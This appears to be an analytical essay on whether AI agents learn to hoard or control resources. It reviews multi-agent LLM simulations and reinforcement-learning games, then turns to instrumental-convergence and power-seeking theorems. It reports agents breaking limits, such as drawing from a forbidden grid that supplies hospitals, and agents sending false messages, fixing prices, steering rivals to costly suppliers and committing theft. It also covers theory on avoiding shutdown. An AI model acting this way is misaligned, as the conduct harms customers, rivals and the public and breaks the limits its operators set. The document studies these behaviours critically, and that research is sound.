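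In games of 1,000 steps with up to 60 agents, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini-2.5-Flash agents shared less when they attacked more. GPT-4.1-mini agents often tried to reproduce, shared little and did not attack.

The researchers then placed two agents side by side with 20 units each and no energy sources. They also repeated the trials with one extra sentence in the prompt, telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game.

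| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | Trials with an attack, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami interpret GPT-4o's drop from 83 to 17 per cent as a sign that its attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct, which the mention of a game switched off. But all the percentages are multiples of one sixth, so there were probably only six trials per condition. If the extra sentence made no difference, a gap as large as five attacks against one would still arise about 8 per cent of the time. (For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the paper's text reverses the two conditions, and the figures above follow its table.)

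Other results fit poorly with a general survival instinct. Gemini-2.5-Pro attacked in half of its trials, yet when told to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal poison zone, it set off through the poison every time. The paper also concludes that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude-Sonnet-4 never attacked in the two-agent trials.

These attacks are robbery rather than denial, because the attacker gains energy it can use and would gain just as much from an inactive victim carrying 20 units. On the larger grid, killing a neighbor also leaves more food for the attacker, so some of those attacks may have been exclusion too.

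### Why some agents stopped gathering

In a version of the game with two rich patches of energy, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. Masumori and Ikegami call the first behavior "satisficing", or settling for enough, but did not test why the models differed.

The rules give agents a reason to stop gathering. When the population is at its limit, agents cannot reproduce, and an agent that stands still for the whole game needs at most 1,000 units of energy. Gathering more than that would be hoarding by the surplus test, unless the agent expected to share the energy or reproduce later. Raising the population limit would show whether the settled agents resume gathering when extra energy becomes useful.

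Some agents may instead have gotten stuck. The paper prints the record of one agent that had 343 units and could see ten energy sources, several of them only two moves away. Spending 4 units would have gained it 50. There were only 24 agents at the time, so it could also have reproduced. The agent wrote that it could focus on "optimizing resource gathering patterns" and then stayed where it was. Its notes from the previous three steps were almost identical, and because the program fed them back into each prompt, rereading its plan to wait may have kept it waiting.

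### When thinking uses up the resource

In the Sugarscape-style game, sending a message cost 1 unit of energy, but written reasoning was free. Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, charged for every token, the small unit of text that a language model produces. The energy cost of a reply is

$$C = 0.015 \times T \times \sqrt{S}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $S$ is the size of the model in billions of parameters. A reply of 4,000 tokens costs a model of size 4 120 units and a model of size 9 180 units. Agents earn energy by answering exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, and shut down when they run out. A donation can restart them.

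Five small models played 30 rounds together. Agents were prompted to maximize their own energy in the individual condition and the group's total energy in the shared condition. The agents never donated in the individual condition. The three smallest models survived every game, while the two larger ones lasted on average 14.0 and 5.2 rounds, respectively, before shutting down.

In the shared condition, one of the small models used 29 per cent of its turns to donate. Most donations went to the two larger models, whose active time rose to 19.2 and 10.4 rounds. But these models earned only 0.45 and 0.36 units for each unit they spent, so keeping them running probably reduced the group's total. Two of the small models now sometimes shut down too. The agents followed the wording of the shared goal but were not very good at working out how to achieve it.

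In the individual condition, the prompt made energy itself the goal and every extra unit counted, so keeping energy was not hoarding. Hansen and colleagues also tested denial directly by adding a sabotage action, which let an agent use 10 units and a turn to make one job worthless to everyone. Only one model used it, four times in all, and only in the individual condition.

This is weak evidence of restraint. The agents' goal was to have more energy, not more than their rivals, so they gained nothing from a rival's loss. Sabotage also took a turn that the agent could have used to earn at least 200 units by solving a job. An agent concerned only with its own energy would therefore rarely choose sabotage. A better test would score each agent on its energy minus the average of the others', which would make sabotage worth considering.

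Agents in the individual condition more often advised several rivals to attempt the same job when the adviser did not plan to attempt it. Agents that succeeded at a job split its reward, so this advice could leave rivals with less and keep other jobs free for the adviser. That would be a mild form of exclusion, but rivals could ignore the advice, and the count does not measure whether the adviser gained.

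### Taking more than survival requires

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) reports the clearest hoarding, in a game where four copies of the same model try to survive 13 turns. Each agent uses 1 unit of power per turn. It can draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery, or take 10 from a power grid that the prompt describes as forbidden because it supplies hospitals and homes. Agents can also give power to one another.

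When power was scarcest, all four agents could have survived by drawing 2.5 units each from the battery, or 10 in total. Qwen-2.5-72B agents instead used the forbidden grid an average of 31.3 times per game, which yields 313 units. Even four agents that started with nothing would need only 52 units for the whole game. When power was abundant and the agents needed no more, they used the grid 19.7 times.

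This is hoarding by the surplus test, because power drains at a fixed rate and the agents therefore have little to insure against. It is not denial, since the agents did not benefit from the harm to the people who depended on the grid. The behavior varied greatly between models. Claude-3.5-Haiku and Gemini-Flash-1.5-8B almost never used the grid, but they failed to share the battery well enough for everyone to survive. Agents gave away almost no power across all 11 models.

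### False messages and low stock

Selling goods gives agents more ways to gain from a rival's shortage. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation from the AI testing company Andon Labs, several agents run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year and compete for customers. They buy from outside suppliers and can send one another emails, money and goods. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 2,583 of these emails, from 20 runs with 13 models, in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*. The prompts told agents to run a profitable business and neither encouraged nor forbade deception.

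A language model acting as judge classified the emails, and a program checked their factual claims against the simulation's records. The study labeled 12.6 per cent of them "misaligned", meaning they contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. About two thirds of these were false claims.

Agents whose stock was in the lowest quarter for their run were more likely to send misaligned emails (odds ratio 1.58, 95 per cent interval 1.09 to 2.29, where 1 would mean no link). If an agent with more stock had a 12 per cent chance of sending one, an agent in the lowest quarter would have about an 18 per cent chance.

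The link weakened when Li and colleagues used other judges. The estimate fell to 1.36 with a Gemini model and 1.31 with a GPT model, and both intervals included 1. It fell to 1.10 when they counted only emails that all three judges flagged, but the link remained significant when they counted emails flagged by at least two. The direction was the same each time, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

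Li and colleagues could not tell whether agents with little stock lied to get more or were too busy to check their facts. Some evidence suggests the agents were not simply ignorant. All 137 false claims about payments concerned facts the sender could have looked up, and in 73 per cent of cases it had read its bank record within the previous simulated day. But an agent can read a record and still make a mistake, and none of the 131 false-claim emails with available reasoning contained a stated intention to deceive.

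Of the 218 misaligned emails with available reasoning, the reasoning confirmed the intent in 33, mostly to fix prices. The true number may be higher, because the researchers saw only summaries of the models' reasoning. Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, who studied agents in the same simulation, was more definite, telling the Harvard Gazette (2026) that the misconduct "was not an accident" and that agents did it deliberately to increase profits. His examples can show that some agents acted deliberately, but not that most false messages were deliberate.

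A false message counts as denial only if the sender benefits from the rival's loss. Lying to obtain a rival's stock is closer to theft, and a careless claim about a payment may benefit nobody. The link between false messages and low stock therefore shows how scarcity may affect honesty, but not how often agents withhold goods.

### Price-fixing and control of supply

Price-fixing is the best-measured tactic in these markets. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 separate business simulations. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing in AI safety* reports that the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. A cartel is neither hoarding nor denial as defined here, because its members gain from customers paying more, not from a rival losing access to goods.

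Agents can also use cartels to mislead competitors. Reece (2026), quoting the news site TechCrunch, describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol and two rivals all bought drinks for $1.50. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 to become the cheapest seller. The agreement was deceptive, but Sol profited from its own extra sales, so this was competition rather than denial.

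Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 deliberately directed competitors to expensive suppliers. This is the closest case to denial, because the advice helps the adviser only if a competitor follows it and pays more. It is also an example of what the economists Salop and Scheffman call raising rivals' costs.

In reasoning quoted by Andon Labs, Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". If it had then threatened to cut off supplies, this could have become denial or exclusion. But the plan alone does not show that the competitor lost access to anything. Agents in the Arena can also buy from outside suppliers, which makes them much harder to cut off.

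Newer models did not consistently use these tactics more. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors did. The report found none of the earlier models' deceptive or power-seeking behavior in Opus 4.8, but some of that behavior returned in Fable 5. Claude Opus 5 fabricated bids from suppliers and broke price truces, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

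Agents' behavior also depended on the other agents around them. In the email study, receiving a misaligned message from another agent multiplied an agent's odds of sending one back by 1.65. Security Boulevard's *Researchers left AI agents alone in a virtual town and watched it* (2026) describes simulated towns in which Claude agents were peaceful among themselves but used intimidation and theft in mixed groups. Harmful tactics can therefore spread within a single game without further training.

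### What the comparison can show

None of these tactics is clearly emergent in the sense used for hide-and-seek. The models were trained on accounts of famines, cartels and price wars, so they may be reproducing strategies from that text. Renaming the elements of the game would not remove this problem, because a model could still recognize the situation.

The prompts also give agents goals and sometimes tactics. In the Energy Society and the power-grid game, the prompts told agents to survive. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the Arena prompt threatened less profitable agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety report for the model. Such a threat gives an agent more to gain from a rival's loss, because it can avoid shutdown by lowering its rivals' profits as well as by raising its own.

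*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) shows how much a prompt's wording affects whether agents cooperate. Two agents bid for a resource and receive shares proportional to their bids. When the prompt told agents to consider only the current round, they bid selfishly. With equal bids of 0.5, each got half the resource and a profit of 0.50. Another prompt explained that both would profit if they lowered their bids, and advised punishing a rival that took advantage by bidding high. The agents then cooperated by bidding less, as the prompt had described. If each bid 0.1, they would still get half the resource but earn 0.90.

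One agent calculated the 0.90 profit in its written reasoning before choosing to keep its bid at 0.1. As written, this is explicit planning, which nobody has shown in the hide-and-seek agents. But written reasoning may leave out what determined the action, or justify a choice the model would have made anyway. An agent's actions can also differ from its written reasoning, as when the Sugarscape agent wrote about gathering and then stood still.

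Text in the prompt can change what these agents do. When Mohammadi and Yavari added notes to the prompt describing guilt after an agent had used the forbidden grid, Qwen-2.5-72B's use of it under scarcity fell from 60 to 13 times per 100 agent-turns. This shows the effect of text the researchers supplied, not of the agent's own reasoning. To test whether that reasoning affects behavior, researchers could edit it before the agent acts, for example by replacing "my rival needs this supplier" with "my rival has another supplier", and see whether the agent still tries to control the supply.

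## Whether learning generally favours cheap rules for controlling resources

A language model may have copied its tactics from human writing, so its behavior can't show what trial-and-error learning produces by itself. The agents in hide-and-seek, Gathering and the commons game are better evidence because they started from random behavior. Their tactics suggest an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

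1. Nobody directly rewarded the agents for locking tools away or driving rivals off.
2. The agents used these tactics without a search program.
3. Similar tactics arose in different games.
4. The tactics are cheap.
5. Learning under competition therefore tends to produce general habits of resource control.

The claim that learning generally favours control could mean that training produces control tactics in a large share of competitive games, which researchers could check by counting the games where this happens. It could also mean that a single trained agent carries a habit of control into games it has never played, which they could check only by testing agents on new games. The tactics in each game came from networks trained on that game alone, so their similarity across games is evidence only about how often training produces control.

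### What indirect reward shows

Gathering best supports the claim that nobody rewarded control. Tagging changed neither player's score, and Leibo and colleagues note that competition for apples was the only potential reason to tag. Hide-and-seek supports the claim less because it was zero-sum, so the hiders' reward rose whenever the seekers failed. Creep denial in OpenAI Five does not support it, because the designers rewarded denial directly.

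Reinforcement learning strengthens any step that leads to later reward, even if the step earns nothing itself, as with walking towards an apple. If agents learn to control resources without being directly rewarded for it, this shows that control can be a useful step, but not that training favours it over other useful steps.

Designers may get attacks without wanting them, because a goal as ordinary as eating apples can lead agents to attack. This supports the argument, but the result depends on how often control helps with the goal. In the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, agents soon stopped tagging while apples were plentiful, then started again when apples ran short. The reward stayed the same, so the change came from what tagging could achieve.

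### What the lack of search shows

None of these agents had a search program, but the Sokoban experiments show that a network can learn to plan internally, so these agents may have planned too. Part of the argument would still hold, because training could make control tactics common whether or not the agents plan. But the word "habits" in the conclusion is accurate only for agents that don't work out the consequences afresh each time.

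The lack of search also limits what agents can discover. A planner could work out in its first game that locking up a tool would help, whereas a model-free agent has to find the tactic by chance. If the agents don't plan, they should be less likely than planners to find control tactics in unfamiliar games, but more likely to keep using the ones they have already learned.

### Cheap to run

According to Baker and colleagues, the default hide-and-seek network had 1.6 million parameters. It chose each action in a single pass. A search program that ran the same network on 800 possible futures before each move would need about 800 times as much computation.

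Using a learned rule takes less computation than a search, but a rule for controlling resources takes no less than a rule for other behavior. A pass through the network takes the same amount of computation whether the hider locks a ramp, leaves it alone or walks in a circle, so the computation needed to run the network doesn't lead training to favor control.

### Cheap to learn

In hide-and-seek, ramp locking took more than 100 million games to appear. Baker and colleagues think the game needs so much experience because its reward is not directly aligned with the resulting behavior. In Gathering, agents learned to pick apples more easily than to aim at a rival, and agents with small networks were less aggressive.

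The best reply is that the agents spent most of those games learning other skills. Once the hiders could drag and lock boxes and the seekers could climb ramps, the hiders needed only about 10 million more games to learn to lock the ramps away. An agent that already has the necessary skills may need relatively little extra training to learn to control resources.

The hiders' next control tactic was harder to learn. They had long known how to lock a box, but they learned to lock all their spare boxes only about 78 million games after the seekers began surfing. One likely reason is that locking a few boxes helps little if the seekers can find an unlocked one. Training works by small improvements, so it should find a tactic more easily when a partial version already helps. This is true of some control tactics but not others, and the same goes for peaceful tactics.

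### Cheap to describe

A short rule such as "lock any ramp" leaves out conditions, so an agent that follows it may keep acting where the action no longer helps. For example, the agents that collected more keys than they could use followed a rule that left out whether there was a chest to open.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cites a similar case in which an agent trained where trees were plentiful learned to chop them down as fast as it could, then caused deforestation in new environments.

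But the length of a rule in English is a poor guide to how complicated it is for a network, which first has to learn to recognize a ramp from numerical inputs. Many peaceful rules are also short. "Leave the ramps alone" is as short as "lock any ramp", and "walk to the nearest apple" is shorter than any rule that also includes a condition for shooting a rival.

Simplicity may therefore favor some kinds of control over others. An agent can start hoarding by ignoring whether it needs more of a resource, which simplifies its rule. Driving off a rival with a beam takes a more complicated rule, because the agent has to track a moving target. Locking a ramp falls in between, because the hider needs to recognize the ramp but not follow the seekers. This fits the results from the key mazes and Gathering, though no experiment has compared the three directly.

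### How selection affects the list of cases

People are more likely to publish and repeat striking results, so seemingly similar examples from very different games, such as locks, beams and guarded entrances, may make control tactics look more common than they are. Suppose researchers train agents in 200 games and control tactics appear in 20 of them. If 80 per cent of those 20 results are published but only 20 per cent of the other 180 are, readers will see 16 games with control tactics and 36 without. They would estimate a rate of 31 per cent when the true rate is 10 per cent.

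The designers' choices also matter, because they supplied the locks and beams and made most of the games zero-sum or food scarce. To see whether one agent would hold a territory, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to that agent alone, writing that they "had to provide it with an advantage". This was a reasonable way to study exclusion, but it can't show how often exclusion appears without such help.

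Defenders of this view can point out that the hiders didn't always need the lock. When they couldn't lock a ramp, they pulled it into their room, and they sometimes pushed one through the outer wall. Agents that can move objects may therefore find their own ways to keep those objects from opponents, although the designers chose to let them grab objects in the first place.

Comparisons within a single game are better evidence, because a preference for publishing striking games can't easily explain why the same kind of agent behaves differently under different conditions.

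| Game and condition | Did control help the agent? | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek, before seekers used ramps | No | Did not consistently remove the ramps |
| Hide-and-seek, after seekers used ramps | Yes | Locked the ramps away |
| Gathering, plentiful apples | Hardly | Tagged little |
| Gathering, scarce apples | Yes | Tagged often |
| Commons game, early in training | No | Stopped tagging |
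| Commons game, after overharvesting began | Yes | Tagged more and more |
| AI Economist, with trade | Probably not, because builders need suppliers | Did not block others |

In each row, the agents controlled resources when doing so helped them and mostly didn't otherwise. This supports a tendency that depends on conditions, but doesn't show how often those conditions occur. Agents also don't always learn a form of control that would benefit them. In hide-and-seek, agents trained with small batches never learned to lock ramps, although the rules and the reward were the same as with larger batches.

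To estimate how often agents learn to control resources, researchers would have to choose a set of games without knowing what agents would do in them, define control beforehand, and report every result. They should also count separately the games in which agents could have controlled a resource and those in which doing so would have raised their reward. Otherwise, a low rate might only mean that agents had nothing to gain from control in most of the games.

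### Whether a habit carries over

In the commons game, agents gradually began tagging at times of greater abundance too. This could be a habit that persisted beyond the conditions that produced it. But the agents may instead have learned that tagging was worthwhile at those times as well, since taggers eventually earned more than non-taggers whatever the others did.

Baker and colleagues transferred hide-and-seek agents to five new tasks, with mixed results. Two of the tasks rewarded the agent for locking boxes, but none included a rival. The tests therefore measure how well agents reuse skills such as remembering and locking, and cannot show whether the agents would deny a resource to a new rival.

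The agents that collected too many keys or cut down too many trees are clearer examples of a rule carrying over. Both rules were about gathering a resource, not keeping it from others, so these cases support the idea that training can produce hoarding in new conditions but provide little evidence about denial or exclusion.

Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on more varied situations. When Thorstad suggested collecting keys without opening chests, OpenAI's GPT-4o replied that this would be "counterproductive". But a model that answers a question correctly may not act on that answer during a game. In the power-grid experiment described earlier, Qwen-2.5-72B agents took far more power than they could use. Varied training may still help, because it exposes an agent to more situations in which an oversimplified rule fails.

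### A theorem about keeping options open

The theory of instrumental convergence, from AI safety research, might apply more generally than the experiments do. It holds that agents with different goals may all seek some of the same things, such as money, because those things are useful for many goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this idea for a single agent.

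They define the POWER of a state as the average reward that an agent could get from it across many possible goals. Let $R$ be a reward function, which gives each state a reward, and let $\mathcal{D}$ be a probability distribution over such functions. If $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the return of the best policy for $R$ from state $s$, then

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

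Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which it can no longer affect. The fraction in front turns the discounted total into an average reward per step.

Suppose an agent can either switch itself off, which leaves it in a state called Off forever, or enter a room. From the room's doorway, it can go to corner A or corner B and stay there forever. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent in Off can only stay there, for an average reward of 1/2, so the POWER of Off is 1/2. An agent in the doorway can choose the better of the two corners, and the larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3, so the POWER of the doorway is 2/3.

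The main result is about which action is best under most goals. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to Off, A and B. Only the reward where it ends up matters to a patient agent, so it enters the room in the four cases where the 3 is at A or B.

The proof pairs reward functions by swapping the rewards of Off and A. If Off was the best place to end up before the swap, the room is best after it. Every reward function that favors Off therefore has a partner that favors the room, so those favoring Off can't be in the majority. Turner and colleagues extend this argument to any set of long-run options that contains a copy of another set, given certain conditions on the environment. In this sense, most reward functions favor keeping options open.

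Seeking POWER is not always best, even under these definitions. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is best for only a third of reward functions because it is a detour for most goals.

### Applying POWER to a locked ramp

Denial can increase POWER if we treat the rivals as a fixed part of the environment. Suppose a hider's rewards for being hidden and for being seen are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. If the ramp is locked, the hider can always get the outcome with the higher reward, so its POWER is 2/3, or about 0.67. If the ramp is free, seekers see the hider in a fifth of the steps when it tries to hide, so its POWER is $1/2 + 0.8 \times 1/6$, or about 0.63.

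The gain comes entirely from the half of the goals under which the hider prefers to stay hidden. Under the other half, it prefers to be seen and can stand in the open, so locking the ramp only wastes time. The result about most goals therefore doesn't explain why the hiders locked ramps, which they did because their actual reward penalized being seen.

Treating the rivals as fixed also leaves out the autocurriculum, in which each side's new strategy gives the other side a new problem to solve. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments, locking the ramps protected the hiders only until the seekers learned to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and ride the box to the hiders' shelter.

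The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the full state and follows an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, and say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER leads an agent to disempower others.

### From optimal policies to trained agents

Later work relaxed the assumption of optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) assumes only that changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect a decision-maker's choices. In one example, the setting is a number from 1 to 6, and the decision-maker chooses A if the number is 1 and B for the other five. The result does not apply to a decision-maker that chooses A at every setting, because it is not retargetable.

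To apply this to hide-and-seek, researchers would need to know how changing the reward changes the behaviour that agents learn. Training with too small a batch might produce the same simple chasing and running under many rewards, and would then be closer to the decision-maker that always chooses A. OpenAI's experiments varied the batch size far more than the reward for hiding, so they don't show how much the learned behaviour depends on the reward.

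*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers an agent that faces a choice about shutdown in a new situation. An altered reward function can match the original on all the training data but differ in the new situation. If the altered function swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting, avoiding shutdown can become the better choice when the discount factor is high enough. The key mazes were similarly ambiguous. But we can't tell which rule training will produce just by counting the rules that fit the data.

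Turner later wrote that the original paper had mistakenly treated reward as what a trained agent pursues, and that optimal policies are a misleading way to think about trained agents. Turner still considers the theorems informative about agents that plan towards goals they represent internally. Nobody has shown that the hide-and-seek agents plan this way.

### POWER with two agents

Stavrianos, working with Turner, describes an earlier conjecture that most sufficiently advanced agents would "fight over resources", but says it was unclear how to formalize this. POWER is hard to extend to several agents because each agent's best policy depends on what the others do.

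*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) continues a series of experiments that simplifies the problem by having the agents learn in turn. First, an agent representing a human learns the best policy for its reward while the other agent moves at random. The experimenters then freeze that policy, and the second agent, representing an AI system, learns the best response to it. They repeat this for many pairs of reward functions and calculate each agent's POWER in every state.

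One experiment placed two agents on a three-by-three grid, which gives 81 combinations of positions. When the agents always had the same rewards, their POWER was perfectly correlated. When their rewards were independent, the correlation was about −0.5, so states that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. With the method used to mix shared and independent rewards, the correlation between POWER values rose to zero when the correlation between rewards reached about 0.2.

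The experiment gave each agent a random reward for every combination of positions, so each agent's reward depended on where the other stood. The agents were competing to control that combination, although they couldn't push or block each other and could stand on the same square. The result therefore doesn't show that agents with unrelated goals can come into conflict when they have nothing to compete over. In Gathering, an agent's reward depended only on its own apples, and plentiful apples removed most of the reason for conflict.

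The experiments also involved calculating the best policies for a tiny world in which one agent couldn't adapt to the other. They show that unrelated goals can lead to opposed interests, but not that neural networks learning side by side will discover ways to control resources.

### When power is worth taking from others

Philosophers have since examined how much these results can predict. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that agents with widely differing goals would seek power. But one agent can have power without reducing anyone else's. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza would all go along with whatever any of them suggested, so each has complete power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly competitive when people want different things and won't give way.

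Tarsney also proves that, without more information about an agent's goals, its options can't always be ranked by power. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other option lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each.

| Agent's goal | Value of ruling out one outcome | Value of favoring one outcome |
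|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent whose goal is easy to satisfy does better by ruling out the bad outcome, while one whose goal is hard to satisfy does better by favoring the good one. Locking a ramp resembles ruling out an outcome, and sending workers to start a second base is closer to favoring one.

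Power-seeking is easier to predict when an agent could gain almost complete control, because such control would help with nearly any goal. Tarsney expects it to be much harder to predict among many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out other desirable options. Most of the games with many players are closer to the second case.

Thorstad goes further and argues that counting goals is little help in predicting what an agent will do. In the fork example, Off could be replaced with a "Dreamland" of three harmless states, any of which the agent can stay in forever. The agent would then have five places to settle, and the best would be in Dreamland for 60 per cent of the ways to assign five different rewards, whereas Off was best for 33 per cent. If agents would choose Dreamland, designers could easily use it to keep them out of trouble. But agents might treat the three states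 as much the same, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to their choices.

Thorstad also distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what it will pursue. Money is useful to most people, but few would rob a bank for it, because they care about other things too. This objection applies less to the agents in Gathering, which had only one source of reward and nothing to make them reluctant to tag a rival. Whether they use a useful tactic depends mainly on whether they discover it during training.

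Even an agent with no such reluctance may benefit from leaving others some power. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. The AI Economist may contain a small example, since a builder that kept its suppliers away from the trees would have had less wood to buy.

### General tendency or local response

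There is a good case that learning agents generally tend to control a resource when a rival's access to it lowers their reward, they have a way to prevent that access, and early, partial attempts already help. Agents learned to do this with locks and with beams, under both Q-learning and PPO, even though designers did not reward control itself. Designers who create these conditions should expect such tactics even if they don't want them.

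The argument that agents are responding to local conditions relies on the same evidence, especially the comparisons within a single game. Ordinary reinforcement learning already explains these results, so there is no need to assume a separate tendency towards control.

The local response better explains denial and exclusion in these games. Hoarding is a partial exception, because the key-collecting agents kept gathering a resource after it stopped being useful. But rules unrelated to resources can also persist after they stop being useful, so this may be a general weakness of learned rules.

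The two accounts predict different behavior in an unfamiliar game. Researchers could train one group of agents on many games in which excluding rivals helps, and another on the same games with enough food for everyone. They would then stop the training and put both groups in a new game where excluding rivals takes time and gains nothing. If the first group had learned a general habit of exclusion, it would lock up more objects and attack more often than the second. The new game would need objects and weapons that neither group had seen, because an agent that keeps firing a familiar beam may have learned only to fire that beam.
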